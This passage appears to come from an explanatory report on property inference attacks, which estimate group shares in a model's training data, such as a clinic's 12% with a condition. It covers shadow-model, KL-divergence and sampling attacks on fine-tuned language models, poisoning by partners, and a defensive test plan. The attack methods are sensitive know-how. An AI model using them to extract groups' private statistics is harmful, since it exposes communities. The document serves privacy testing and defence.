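Suppose a regional health authority trains a model on records from 50 clinics, including the one that serves the community. It then trains a twin on the other 49, adding more patients from those clinics to keep the datasets the same size. If the tester estimates the community's share at 12% from the full model and 10% from the twin, the community's records probably account for the difference. If both estimates are 12%, perhaps because neighbouring communities drink the same contaminated water, withholding the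 community's records would not have kept the figure secret.

Twin models are less informative for the clinic's own model, because all the clinic's records come from the community. A twin would have to be trained on records from another clinic's patients, who may also be older or live further away. Any difference between the two models could reflect those traits rather than the condition.

### Which controls make a test valid?

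Even with a good baseline, an attack may succeed by detecting something other than the sensitive fact. An attack by Ganju and colleagues distinguished models trained on census data with 38% women from those trained on data with 65% women, with 97% accuracy. Suri and Evans reproduced that figure under the original conditions. When they prepared the data more carefully, accuracy fell to 62% and the advantage fell from 0.94 to 0.24, because the attack had mostly been detecting other differences between the datasets.

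One of their changes was to give the tester and the trainer separate records. A tester who builds shadow models from the same records as the trainer may recognise the dataset instead of inferring its make-up. In an experiment with computer-network data, Suri and Evans achieved near-perfect accuracy when both sides drew records from the same pool, but their best attack was right 63% of the time when the pools were separate.

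Equal dataset sizes matter because the easiest way to change a share is to delete records. To raise the clinic's share from 12% to 24%, a tester might keep all 600 patients with the condition and drop patients without it until 2,500 of the 5,000 records remained. The new model would learn from half as much data and probably make more errors. The tester could then tell the two models apart by their error rates and wrongly attribute the difference to the share of patients with the condition.

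In a shorter version of their paper, *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021), Suri and Evans describe two more precautions. They sampled records at random and balanced the datasets so that changing one ratio would not change another, including the ratio of outcomes the model predicts.

For the clinic, holding the outcomes constant would remove part of the leak, since the scheduling company could estimate the share from the overall rate of missed appointments. The clinic needs both a test that fixes this rate, to check whether the model leaks in some other way, and a test that lets the rate vary, which is closer to what the company would see.

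The 2024 paper *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* examines tests of membership inference on large models. These tests compared records in the training data with records outside it, but the two sets differed so much in other ways that simple attacks with no knowledge of the model could tell them apart. The paper concludes that these evaluations "cannot be trusted" and recommends datasets with a random split between the two sets.

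A valid test also needs several secret values. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Llama-1, to answer medical questions, then tried to estimate the share of female patients in the fine-tuning data. One attack's estimates were off by less than 1.5 percentage points when the true share was 70%, but by 36.5 points when it was 30%. Even before fine-tuning, 64% of the patients in the model's output were female, so the attack's accuracy at 70% was largely a coincidence.

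Training results depend on which records the trainer happens to draw and on the model's random starting point, so each secret value needs repeated runs. Suri and Evans trained 1,000 target models for each distribution and repeated each experiment ten times. Language models cost far more to train, so tests of them are smaller. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) set the share of female patients at three levels, with three datasets for each.

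Researchers should report the uncertainty in their results, which can be large when they test only a few models. If a tester's errors at a given share have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their average over 20 models has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Over three models, the standard error is about 0.9 points, which may be as large as the improvement being measured.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, whatever controls are used, because a better attack may succeed. Suri and colleagues tried earlier attacks on models trained on Texas hospital records, and these did no better than chance at telling whether the training data was 50% or 20% women. Their own new attack, which needed only black-box access, was right 89% of the time.

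### A test plan for the clinic's model

The clinic could test its appointment model before handing it to the scheduling company. The models are small, so training a hundred of them takes little compute.

1. **Define the leak.** The clinic writes down the secret, which is the share of its patients with the condition, and the access that the company will have. It also decides in advance how much improvement over the baseline would count as a leak, for example 1 percentage point.

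2. **Set the baseline.** The tester gathers whatever the company could find without the model, such as the regional figure of 10%, and commits to a best guess.

3. **Separate the data.** The clinic trains the target models on its own records. The tester works with records from a neighbouring hospital, and somebody outside the test checks that no patient appears in both sets.

4. **Build the training sets.** The clinic draws random sets of 2,000 records in which 4%, 8%, 12%, 16% or 20% of patients have the condition, with 20 sets for each share. Even the highest share requires only 400 of the 600 patients with the condition, so the sets can differ from one another. The clinic then makes a second batch in which the rate of missed appointments is the same at every share.

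5. **Hide the answers.** A colleague trains a model on each set and numbers the models at random. The tester does not know which shares the clinic used.

6. **Run the attacks.** The tester trains shadow models of the same type as the clinic's, on hospital records with a range of shares, and submits one estimate for each target model. Simple attacks should come first. In about 30% of the experiments by Suri and Evans, a cheap test based on the model's accuracy beat a far more expensive attack on its parameters.

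7. **Score each share separately.** A guess of 10% is off by 6, 2, 2, 6 and 10 points at the five shares. If the tester is off by 2 points at every share, the improvements are 4, 0, 0, 4 and 8 points. An average of 3.2 points would suggest a substantial leak, but at 12%, the clinic's real share, the model adds nothing to the public figure. The clinic should report the standard error for each share, and n_leaked if it wants to compare the result with other studies.

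8. **Test the real model.** The tester attacks the model trained on all 5,000 records, along with several twins trained on 5,000 hospital patients whose records the tester has not seen. Similar estimates from the real model and the twins would suggest that the clinic's records are not the source of the figure.

9. **Publish with care.** The clinic can release the results for the shares it constructed, which are evenly spaced and so do not single out the true one. It should keep the results for the real model to itself. If it announced that the regional figure of 10% was off by 2 points, readers would know that the true share was either 8% or 12%.

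## What do predictive models reveal about the make-up of their training data, and why?

Researchers have run tests like the clinic's on many other models, and the results vary widely. Suri and Evans used models that predict income to estimate the share of women in census records, and their estimates were typically off by 23 percentage points. When they used models that predict age to estimate the share of girls in a set of children's hand X-rays, they were typically off by about 3 points.

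### Tests that read a model's parameters

Ateniese and colleagues, who first identified the threat, could infer the accents of the people whose recordings were used to train a speech recogniser. They attacked support vector machines and hidden Markov models, two older kinds of model. They trained shadow models on data with and without the property they wanted to detect, then trained a second model, called a meta-classifier, on the shadow models' parameters. The meta-classifier learns which patterns in the parameters go with the property, and the tester then applies it to the target model.

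This worked poorly on neural networks, which consist of layers of small units. If two units in a layer swap places and keep their connections, the network makes the same predictions, but its parameters are listed in a different order. A layer of 32 units has more than 10³⁵ possible orders. In 2018, Ganju and colleagues solved this problem with a meta-classifier that processes each unit's parameters in the same way and adds up the results, so the order of the units doesn't matter. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Ganju's team used models that detect hidden cryptocurrency mining to infer whether the computers that produced the training data were vulnerable to two well-known hardware attacks.

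Ganju's method requires white-box access and a lot of computing, since the tester trains about 800 shadow models for each candidate share. Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020), in *Dataset-Level Attribute Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, showed that a tester doesn't need the model's parameters. They sent each shadow model the same queries, usually 1,000, and trained the meta-classifier on the answers. They needed only about 100 shadow models.

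### Tests that compare predictions

Three simpler tests don't need a meta-classifier. One is the loss test, in which the tester runs the target model on records from each candidate population and picks the population where the model makes fewer errors.

The loss test would fail on the clinic's model if one population is easier to predict than the other. Suppose, as before, that patients with the condition miss 30% of their appointments and other patients miss 10%. A model that predicts everyone will attend is right 89% of the time if 5% of patients have the condition, and 87.6% if 12% do. The test would therefore return "5%" for every such model, whatever its training data.

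The threshold test corrects for this. The tester trains some shadow models on each candidate population, measures their accuracy on both sets of records, and keeps the set on which the two groups of models differ most. The tester then looks for the accuracy cut-off that best separates the groups. If models trained at 12% score about 88% on that set and models trained at 5% score about 86%, the cut-off might be 87%. A target model that scores 87.5% would then count as a 12% model.

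Two models can make the same number of errors and still give different probabilities. The KL divergence test, which Suri and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses those probabilities. For a single query, it measures how far the target model's answer is from a shadow model's answer:

D = Σ N(c) log(N(c) / M(c)),

where N(c) is the probability that the shadow model gives to outcome c, M(c) is the probability that the target model gives to it, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. If the two models agree exactly, D is zero.

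Suppose the clinic's model gives a patient a 13% chance of missing an appointment. A shadow model trained at 5% gives 11%, and one trained at 12% gives 12.5%. The divergences are about 0.0019 and 0.0001, so the target is closer to the model trained at 12%. The tester averages the divergence over many queries and repeats the comparison for many pairs of shadow models, one from each population. Each pair counts as one vote for the population whose model is closer to the target, and the tester chooses the population with the most votes.

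### Results on census records, X-rays, faces and networks

Suri and Evans trained meta-classifiers to estimate shares directly. The table compares their root mean squared error with the error from always guessing 50%. The true shares ranged from 0% to 100%, except in the X-ray data, where the range was 20% to 80%. The last column gives n_leaked, the leaked-sample equivalent.

| Training data and task | Share estimated | Error with the model | Error guessing 50% | n_leaked |
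|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, predicting income | Women | 23 points | 32 points | 8.8 |
| Census records, predicting income | White people | 30 points | 32 points | 6.0 |
| Face photos, detecting smiles | Women | 17 points | 32 points | 10.6 |
| Face photos, predicting gender | Young people | 22 points | 32 points | 5.1 |
| Hand X-rays, predicting age | Girls | 3 points | 20 points | 269.4 |

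Most estimates of the share of women in the census data fell between 20% and 60%, regardless of the true share. A tester using such a tool would probably overestimate a share as low as the clinic's 12%.

Choosing between two candidate shares was also hard unless they were far apart. To be right 75% of the time about the share of women, Suri and Evans needed a gap of about 50 percentage points for the census models and 20 for the X-ray models. The clinic's candidates, 5% and 12%, are only 7 points apart. But the attacks on the census models were nearly perfect when one of the candidate datasets contained no women or no men. It may be much easier to tell whether a small community is in the data than to measure its share.

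Some of the largest leaks came from graph data, which record connections between things. Suri and Evans trained models on a network of computer science papers linked by citations, then estimated the average number of links per paper from those models. They were typically off by about 0.6 links, when the true average ranged from 9 to 17.

*Group Property Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows that an attacker can infer facts about groups in the network a model was trained on, such as whether a social network had more male than female members, or more links between men than between women. With query access to the model and 20% of the training network, the attack was right 90% to 100% of the time about members and 72% to 92% of the time about links. A model trained on a social network could therefore reveal how closely a community keeps to itself, as well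 as how large it is.

### The KL test finds more

The KL test showed that some models leaked much more than earlier tests had suggested. Suri and colleagues used 50 shadow models for each candidate distribution and tried to tell a share of 50% from ten other shares between 0% and 100%. For the citation network, they compared an average of 13 links with eight other averages. The table gives the average accuracy, and guessing would score 50%. The parameter test is Ganju's meta-classifier, which needs white-box access.

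| Training data | Secret | Threshold test | Parameter test | KL test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | Share of women | 61.3% | 81.0% | 82.5% |
| Census records | Share of white people | 59.4% | 75.4% | 83.7% |
| Texas hospital records | Share of women | 51.2% | 51.3% | 82.5% |
| Texas hospital records | Share of Hispanic patients | 50.0% | 50.1% | 82.4% |
| Hand X-rays | Share of girls | 64.0% | 95.2% | 94.5% |
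| Face photos, detecting smiles | Share of women | 55.4% | 68.4% | 85.3% |
| Face photos, detecting open mouths | Share with wavy hair | 50.6% | 86.1% | 62.1% |
| Citation network | Average links per paper | 50.1% | 71.9% | 92.6% |

In most rows, the KL test did better using only queries than the parameter test did using the whole model. A tester with the parameters can also run queries, so white-box access cannot reveal less than query access. Suri and colleagues suggest that the relevant patterns are hard for meta-classifiers to find among so many parameters. A low score on the parameter test is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

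The averages combine easy and hard comparisons, and accuracy differed widely between them. For the share of women in census data, the standard deviation across the ten comparisons was about 18 points. Using more shadow models also raised average accuracy, from 73.0% with five per distribution to 89.7% with 400.

#### Conflicting reports on the Texas hospital data

The Texas results are the closest to the clinic's situation, but the paper contradicts itself about them. In its table, the KL test has an accuracy of about 82% for each of the three secrets tested, and an n_leaked of 3.7 or 3.8. Yet the text reports "very little leakage for most cases" in the Texas data and calls the near-absence of risk surprising. It describes the leakage from census data as "substantial", although the census scores are similar, with n_leaked at 3.3 and 4.2. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the KL test found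 meaningful leakage in every dataset.

The appendix describes how the researchers divided the data and how many models they trained, but does not explain the discrepancy. The passage fits the older tests, which scored between 50% and 52.4% on the Texas data, while the parameter test reached 81.0% on census data. Perhaps it describes those tests, or was written before the final KL results. If the table is right, models trained on hospital records can leak about as much as models trained on census records. Someone would need to rerun the experiment to be sure.

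### What if the tester knows less?

In these experiments, the tester saw the target model's probabilities and built shadow models of the same type. Suri and colleagues also relaxed both conditions.

Some models return only a label, such as "will attend", without a probability. The KL formula cannot handle probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers replaced them with 0.01 and 0.99. For the share of women in census data, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 77.3%, then rose to 80.5% when they averaged the labels from ten slightly altered copies of each query. For the share of women in face photos, it fell from 85.3% to 77.8%, and averaging raised it to 79.3%. Hiding the probabilities would therefore give the clinic little protection.

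Using the wrong type of shadow model made a bigger difference. When the target was a two-layer neural network trained on census data, two- and three-layer shadow networks both gave an accuracy of about 82.5%. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, gave 69.7%, and linear models gave 56.6%. Linear target models were the most exposed, as attacks using linear shadow models identified their training distribution every time. The clinic's appointment model might well be linear, since simple models are common for this kind of task.

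Image models often start from a feature extractor, a network someone else has trained to turn pictures into numbers. In the face-photo experiment, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.0% when the tester used a ready-made extractor but the trainer had built a network from scratch.

### Three causes of leakage

Hartmann and colleagues identified three reasons why a model can reveal its training distribution. One is that the relationship between inputs and outcomes may differ between the candidate populations, as with the retailer's surfboard sales.

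The other two causes apply even if the relationship is the same in both populations. The first is that a model may be too simple to capture the relationship, so its errors depend on which people it learned from. Suppose the true relationship is y = x + 1, but the model can only learn y = bx. If most training records have x near 1, the best b is about 2. If most have x near 4, the best b is about 1.25. Anyone who sees b therefore learns something about the people in the data. Hartmann and colleagues call this a wrong inductive bias, meaning the model's built-in assumptions do not match the data.

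Leakage can also arise because the training data are finite. Suppose the clinic's model estimates how often patients with the condition miss appointments, and the true rate is 30%. The standard error is about 1.9 percentage points with 600 such patients in the training data and 2.9 points with 250. An estimate of 38% is much more likely with 250 patients, so it is evidence that the training data contain the lower share of patients with the condition.

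Hartmann and colleagues tested whether attacks could exploit each cause by creating artificial datasets that isolated it and training 1,024 target models for each experiment. The attacks succeeded in all three cases. Models that fitted the data better leaked more when the relationship differed between populations, but generally leaked less when it was the same. In the latter case, larger training sets also reduced the leak. Collecting more records could therefore make the clinic's problem better or worse, depending on the cause.

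### Does deleting the sensitive column help?

The clinic might try to protect the 12% by deleting diagnoses before training. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of deletion on several datasets, including one of more than 55,000 patients used to predict whether a patient will stay in hospital. Their tester had to work out whether one sex made up 33% or 67% of another hospital's records. It was 73% accurate when the model's inputs included gender and 69% accurate when they did not. On a network of Amazon products, the tester had to work out whether most products were books, and the same kind of deletion lowered its accuracy from 86% to 72%.

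Deleting the sensitive column has so little effect because other columns contain some of the same information. In the hospital data, 15 of the 139 other inputs were noticeably correlated with gender. The clinic's prescription records would probably reveal the condition in the same way.

Deleting the diagnosis column can even make the leak worse, because it can make the ideal model depend on the secret share of patients with the condition. If the clinic's model has the diagnosis as an input, its ideal prediction is a 30% chance of a missed appointment for patients with the condition and 10% for everyone else, whatever that share is. If it has neither the diagnosis nor anything related to it, the ideal prediction is the overall rate of missed appointments, which rises with the share.

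Hartmann and colleagues make this argument more generally. Many experimenters create their candidate datasets by changing how often a trait appears in one original dataset. If the trait is one of the model's inputs, the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, which rules out the first cause of leakage, but the relationship can change if the trait is not an input.

Zhang and colleagues found an increase of this kind when they added an artificial trait to the hospital data and tied it to the outcome but not to the other inputs. When the target was a neural network, removing the trait from the inputs raised the attack's accuracy from 74% to 98%. With census data, accuracy was 98% whether or not the inputs included the trait.

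The same reasoning may help explain why the X-ray models leaked so much more than the census models, which Suri and Evans could not account for. Unlike the census models, the X-ray models did not have sex as an input. Girls' bones mature earlier than boys', so the same X-ray can suggest a different age for a girl than for a boy. In a later experiment by Suri and colleagues, models that predicted a child's sex from an X-ray were right only about 66% of the time. A model that predicts age from X-rays therefore has to average over girls and boys to some extent, and that average depends on the share of training images that show girls. The explanation also fits the face-photo models, which leaked much less, because a person's sex is usually visible in a face photo. Neither study tested the explanation directly.

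### The unclear role of correlation

The evidence is mixed on whether a model leaks a trait that is unrelated to its task. In Zhang and colleagues' hospital data, gender was almost uncorrelated with hospital stays, yet the attack still worked. But in their artificial tests on neural networks, the attack's accuracy was close to 50% when the trait was unrelated to the outcome. The weak correlations in real data may be enough for the attack to work.

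Suri and colleagues found that a stronger correlation between trait and task did not consistently mean a larger leak. For four trait-task pairs in face photos, with correlations of about 0, 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, the KL test's average accuracy was 62.1%, 85.3%, 86.3% and 76.7%, respectively. They also swapped the trait and the task in the X-ray data, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Accuracy rose from 94.5% when the secret was the share of girls to 99.8% when it was the mix of ages.

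They suggest that using a trait that is uncorrelated with its task does not help a model. That fits the KL test's low score for wavy hair, which had almost no correlation with open mouths. But the parameter test reached 86.1% on the same models, so the parameters apparently held information that the KL test could not recover from the predictions.

For graph models, Wang and Wang point to indirect correlations and to some groups influencing a model more than others. The clinic therefore cannot assume that the 12% is safe just because the condition has little to do with attendance.

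### Leakage during training

Suri and colleagues found that in most cases the risk was already high after one epoch (one pass through the training data), before the model had become good at its task. In their experiment with face photos, the risk grew as training continued, then shrank once the model began to overfit, that is, to learn details of individual records that do not apply to new ones.

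Stopping early would therefore not protect the clinic's secret. Training for too long might, but overfitting makes membership inference easier, so the clinic would protect the community's figure while putting individual patients' privacy at greater risk. Across the experiments, more accurate models tended to leak more, with a correlation above 0.55.

### When several organisations train together

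Organisations sometimes use cryptography to train a joint model without showing one another their records. This protects the records during training, but each organisation can still query the finished model. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, the tester was one of two such organisations, and it could train shadow models on its own records combined with different guesses about the other's data.

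A partner that joins later may be especially exposed, because the others can compare the model before and after it joins. Zhang and colleagues tested this using census data with gender removed. They correctly identified the majority sex in the newcomer's records between 63% and 87% of the time, depending on the mix of men and women in each partner's data.

Having more partners makes it harder to work out whose data caused a pattern. If 50 clinics of equal size pool their records and the share with the condition at one of them rises from 4% to 12%, the overall share rises by only 0.16 percentage points. Partners in federated learning may see more, since each trains on its own data and shares model updates during training. Earlier researchers inferred facts from updates based on as few as 32 records.

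A dishonest partner could also add misleading records to the training data, which researchers call poisoning. Carefully chosen records can make the model's predictions depend more strongly on the secret share. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that poisoning makes these attacks more effective. Most of the tests above assume that the tester cannot influence training, so they may understate the risk from a partner who can.

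### What newer attacks add

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, combined property inference with other attacks. One combination used adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a model fail. The size of the change needed can differ between models trained on different mixes of data, so measuring it gives the tester more evidence about the mix. For an image classifier trained on a standard set of small photographs, this raised the accuracy of property inference from 89.0% to 96.0%.

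Liu and colleagues also used property inference to improve attacks on individuals. They estimated how common a trait was in the training data, then used that estimate to build a better-balanced set of examples for attribute inference. The accuracy of attribute inference rose from 50.0% to 89.4%, while membership inference improved only slightly, from 63.1% to 66.9%. These results weaken Domingo-Ferrer's argument that property inference poses no significant privacy risk, because a fact about a group can help an attacker learn about its members.

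Another attack from 2025 needs no shadow models. Abascal and colleagues studied systems in which one network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that several tasks use. If the network was trained on a group's data, its embeddings of records from that group tend to be related to one another. A tester can look for this pattern using new records from the group, although the attack works better with records from the training data. The attack shows whether the group's data were in the training set but does not give a figure such as the 12%.

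### The need for similar data

Nearly all of these tests assume that the tester has data much like the trainer's. Even when the two have separate records, both sets usually come from the same source, with the same columns and recording practices. Suri and colleagues call the assumption of similar data strong and often unlikely to hold, and they leave the case of testers with limited data to future work. Because they need similar data, many attacks that researchers describe as black-box are grey-box in the terms used here.

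To build shadow models from data in which 5% and 12% of patients have the condition, a tester also needs to know which patients in its own records have it. If those patients come from another community, they may differ in age, income or distance from the clinic, and the tester could mistake the effects of those differences for a higher or lower share of patients with the condition.

There is some evidence that the tester's setup need not closely match the trainer's. Wang and Wang's attacks still worked when the tester's network had a different structure and came from a different field. Liu and colleagues, however, assume the tester has data from the same distribution as the trainer's.

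In the clinic's case, a neighbouring hospital with thousands of diagnosed patients is therefore better able to run the test than the scheduling company, unless the company can get similar records elsewhere. But the hospital may have less to learn.

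## Do language models reveal who is in their fine-tuning data?

The scheduling company could hardly attack the appointment model without its own patient records, but it might not need any to attack a language model. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a chatbot on 5,000 exchanges, one per patient, in which the patient describes a problem and a doctor replies. A model trained this way can also write new patient messages. An employee of the company could have it write 1,000 and count how many mention the condition. If about 120 do, the employee has found the 12%.

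Huang and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 with a benchmark called PropInfer. It uses ChatDoctor, a collection of patients' medical questions and doctors' replies. They tried to recover the share of female patients and the shares of dialogues about mental disorders (5.10%), digestive disorders (12.68%) and childbirth (10.6%), a category that includes pregnancy and infertility. The language model GPT-4o labelled the dialogues by sex and diagnosis, and people who checked a sample agreed with all 100 sex labels and 97% of 200 diagnosis labels.

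For the female share, Huang and colleagues built training sets of 6,500 dialogues in which 30%, 50% or 70% of patients were female, with three sets for each share. For the diagnoses, they trained each model three times on the same 50,000 dialogues. Each diagnosis therefore has only one true share, which makes those results weaker evidence.

They fine-tuned Llama-1, Pythia and Llama-3, three open models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Llama-1 and Pythia came out before the ChatDoctor data, so they cannot have learned the answers in their original training.

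### Training on answers or on whole dialogues

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning adjusts the model so that it gives higher probability to the tokens in the new data, and the trainer chooses which tokens count. If the whole dialogue counts, training minimises

−Σ log f(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where f is the probability that the model gives to each token tᵢ after reading the ones before it. If only the doctor's answer counts, training minimises

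−Σ log f(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where x is the patient's message and y is the reply.

A whole-dialogue model learns to write patients' messages as well as doctors' replies, so it has to learn how often the patients are women. An answer-only model learns how a doctor replies to a given message, and training doesn't count its mistakes in predicting the message. But the messages still affect what it learns. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of memorisation, explains that the model reads the input when it predicts the answer, so the input influences the changes to its parameters.

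### Counting texts and counting words

The sampling attack needs only black-box access. The tester gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question." and lets it continue. Huang and colleagues generated 2,000 texts from each of three openings, had GPT-4o label the patient's sex in each text, and dropped the unclear cases. The estimate is the share of the remaining texts with a female patient, averaged over the three openings.

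The word-frequency attack needs grey-box access because it uses shadow models. The tester fine-tunes 35 to 42 of them on separate dialogues, with female shares from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points. Each shadow model generates about 100,000 texts per opening. The tester finds the words whose frequency best tracks the female share and trains a small model to estimate the share from those frequencies.

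For whole-dialogue Llama-1 models, the best words were obvious ones such as "female", "her" and "his", with correlations of about 0.95 in either direction. For answer-only models, the correlations were weaker and the words less direct, including "ovaries" and "spotting" for Llama-1, "football" for Pythia, and "cigarette" and "quit" for Llama-3. Some of these words probably reflect real differences between men's and women's questions. Others may be coincidences, since the attack searches an entire vocabulary using only about 40 models.

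Huang and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. In one, they asked the model directly what percentage of patients in its data were female. In the other, they used shadow models but compared perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The table gives each method's average error, in percentage points, across the three true shares of female patients. Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points.

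| Model | Fine-tuned on | Asking directly | Perplexity | Sampling | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | Whole dialogues | 16.4 | 18.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | Whole dialogues | no answer | 7.9 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3 | Whole dialogues | 12.7 | 14.6 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Llama-1 | Answers only | 15.3 | 20.7 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | Answers only | no answer | 19.8 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | Answers only | 13.0 | 19.1 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

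Anyone who could query the models fine-tuned on whole dialogues could estimate the female share of the training data by sampling their output. For Llama-3, the average error was 0.61 percentage points when the true share was 30%, 1.33 points at 50% and 1.25 points at 70%. For the models fine-tuned only on answers, sampling did worse than always guessing 50%. The word-frequency attack recovered some information from two of these three models, but its error of 13.1 points for Pythia was no real improvement on always guessing 50%.

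Asking the models directly mostly failed. Llama-1's errors suggest that it gave a figure slightly above 50% whatever the true share was, and Pythia produced no output at all. The one striking success, Llama-1's figure for digestive disorders, was off by only 0.18 points, but the error was the same for all three answer-only models, which would fit a stock answer of one eighth, or 12.5%. On childbirth, the same models were off by 9.2 points.

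The word-frequency results probably overstate the attack's accuracy. The true shares of 30%, 50% and 70% were all among the seven shares used for the shadow models, and the prediction model often seems to have returned one of those seven values. For example, the whole-dialogue Llama-3 models at 50% had an average error of 3.33 points and a standard deviation of 4.7, which is what two exact estimates and one miss of 10 points would produce. The attack would probably be less accurate if the shadow models did not include the true share.

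The attack's accuracy can also depend on knowing which model the trainer started from. When Huang and colleagues used Llama-3 shadow models against answer-only Llama-1 targets, the error at true shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 percentage points to 20, which is no better than guessing 50%. The mismatch made little difference for whole-dialogue targets.

### How many records is the leak worth?

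The lowest error from sampling, 0.61 points for whole-dialogue Llama-3 models at a 30% share, can be converted into a leaked-sample equivalent. Squaring the average error gives

n_leaked = 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.0061² ≈ 5,600 records.

But the formula uses the average of the squared errors, which is larger than the square of the average error whenever the errors vary. Huang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.77 points across the three models, so the average squared error is 0.61² + 0.77² ≈ 0.965 square points. This lowers the score to about 2,200 records.

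The two scores differ so much because of one model. An average error of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.77 imply that two of the three estimates were within about 0.13 points of the truth and the third was off by 1.7. Squaring the errors gives the third estimate nearly all the weight. Had it been as accurate as the others, the score would have exceeded 100,000 records, many times the size of the training set.

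Even the figure of 2,200 is approximate, because it applies to an unlimited population, while the secret here is the share in one set of 6,500 dialogues. Someone who sampled that set without replacement would match the attack's accuracy after about 1,600 dialogues.

The number of texts the tester generates also limits the score. Even if a model reproduced the 30% share perfectly, an estimate from 6,000 texts would have a standard error of 0.59 points. Much of the remaining error may therefore come from the tester's sampling, and generating more texts might reduce it. With 500 texts, the standard error would be about 2 points. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that about 500 texts brought Llama-3's average error below 2 points, so an attacker would not need many queries.

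Another result in the same paper casts some doubt on the 0.61 figure. In a separate experiment on defences, the average estimate for undefended whole-dialogue Llama-3 models was 35.5% when the true share was 30%. That error of 5.5 points is about what a random sample of only 70 records would typically give. The estimates at 50% and 70% are close to the true shares in both experiments, and the paper does not explain the difference at 30%.

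### The pull of the original model

Before fine-tuning, 64.2% of the patients in Llama-1's output were female, compared with 62.6% for Llama-3 and 67.7% for Pythia. Answer-only training did little to correct this skew. When the true female share was 30%, sampling gave estimates of about 67% for Llama-1, 54% for Llama-3 and 77% for Pythia, which was further from the true share than Pythia's output before fine-tuning.

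These habits are a good guide to the real data. Of the 29,791 ChatDoctor dialogues in which the patient's sex was clear, 64.5% involved female patients. Sampling Llama-1 without any fine-tuning would have given an estimate within 0.3 points of that figure. Fine-tuning could reveal something new about the female share only because the researchers had changed it.

The clinic's chatbot therefore reveals most when the community is unusual. If 4% of medical questions on the internet concern the condition, an untuned model might mention it in roughly 4% of its texts. The employee would learn something from the chatbot only if fine-tuning moved that figure towards 12%.

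### Why diagnoses leaked either way

Huang and colleagues used only the sampling attack on the diagnoses, because building a matching set of dialogues for several diagnoses at once would have been hard. A real tester using shadow models would face the same difficulty. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

| Diagnosis | Model | Before fine-tuning | Answers only | Whole dialogues |
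|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders (5.10%) | Llama-1 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| | Pythia | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| | Llama-3 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Digestive disorders (12.68%) | Llama-1 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| | Pythia | 9.6 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| | Llama-3 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Childbirth (10.6%) | Llama-1 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| | Pythia | 9.9 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| | Llama-3 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 4.6 |

Digestive disorders are the closest match to the clinic's condition, since their share is also about 12%. Training on whole dialogues brought the error below 2 points for all three models. Llama-3 leaked just as much when trained on answers alone.

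Huang and colleagues suspect that diagnoses leaked under both methods because they appear in the doctor's reply as well as the patient's message. A patient's sex appears mainly in the message. If they are right, answer-only training might hide how many of the clinic's patients are women, but it would do much less to hide the 12%, because doctors mention the condition in their replies.

The attack did badly on childbirth. Before fine-tuning, only 0.28% of Llama-3's texts were about it, and even whole-dialogue training left the estimate 4.6 points off. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model avoid sensitive subjects such as pregnancy and abortion. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-1 and Pythia had no comparable safety training, yet their errors imply that only about 0.7% of their texts were about childbirth before fine-tuning. A stigmatised condition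 could be similarly hard to measure if the original model rarely writes about it. An employee who counted mentions of it would then underestimate the clinic's share.

### Tests on newer models

The PropInfer models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. In a June 2026 follow-up paper, Huang and colleagues noted that these two attacks were still the only ones shown to work on language models. Their new tests on Llama-1 gave similar results. The sampling attack was off by 3.5 points for whole-dialogue models and 18.1 points for answer-only models. The word-frequency attack was off by 3.3 and 10.0 points, respectively.

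They also tested Qwen-2.5-7B on a set of medical calculations based on patients' notes. The secret was the share of examples that used a particular formula for kidney function, which they set at 3%, 5% or 7%. Always guessing 5% would be off by 1.3 points on average. With whole-text training, sampling was off by 1.0 points and word frequency by 0.9, both less than half a point better than always guessing 5%. With answer-only training, word frequency was still off by 0.9 points, but sampling was off by 20.8.

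The large sampling error again reflects the model's default tendencies. In early trials, the model often calculated body mass index when asked for a medical value, so the researchers told it to choose something else. Its next choices evidently had little to do with the training data.

In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) tested a newer but much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Rane fine-tuned 36 copies on 18 public datasets in five fields: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. Each copy then answered 200 everyday prompts, such as a request to describe a morning routine. Using only these answers, a classifier identified the field correctly 64% of the time for datasets it had never seen, against 20% by chance. Because there were only 18 datasets, this estimate has a wide error range, from about 42% to 86%.

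The classifier could also match a copy to its exact dataset 98% of the time, even though many of the copies were trained on largely different samples of that dataset. Rane concludes that the traces come from the dataset's overall distribution rather than from particular examples. Property inference relies on this kind of information, but the experiment did not try to estimate what share of a dataset a group makes up.

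#### Pretraining data

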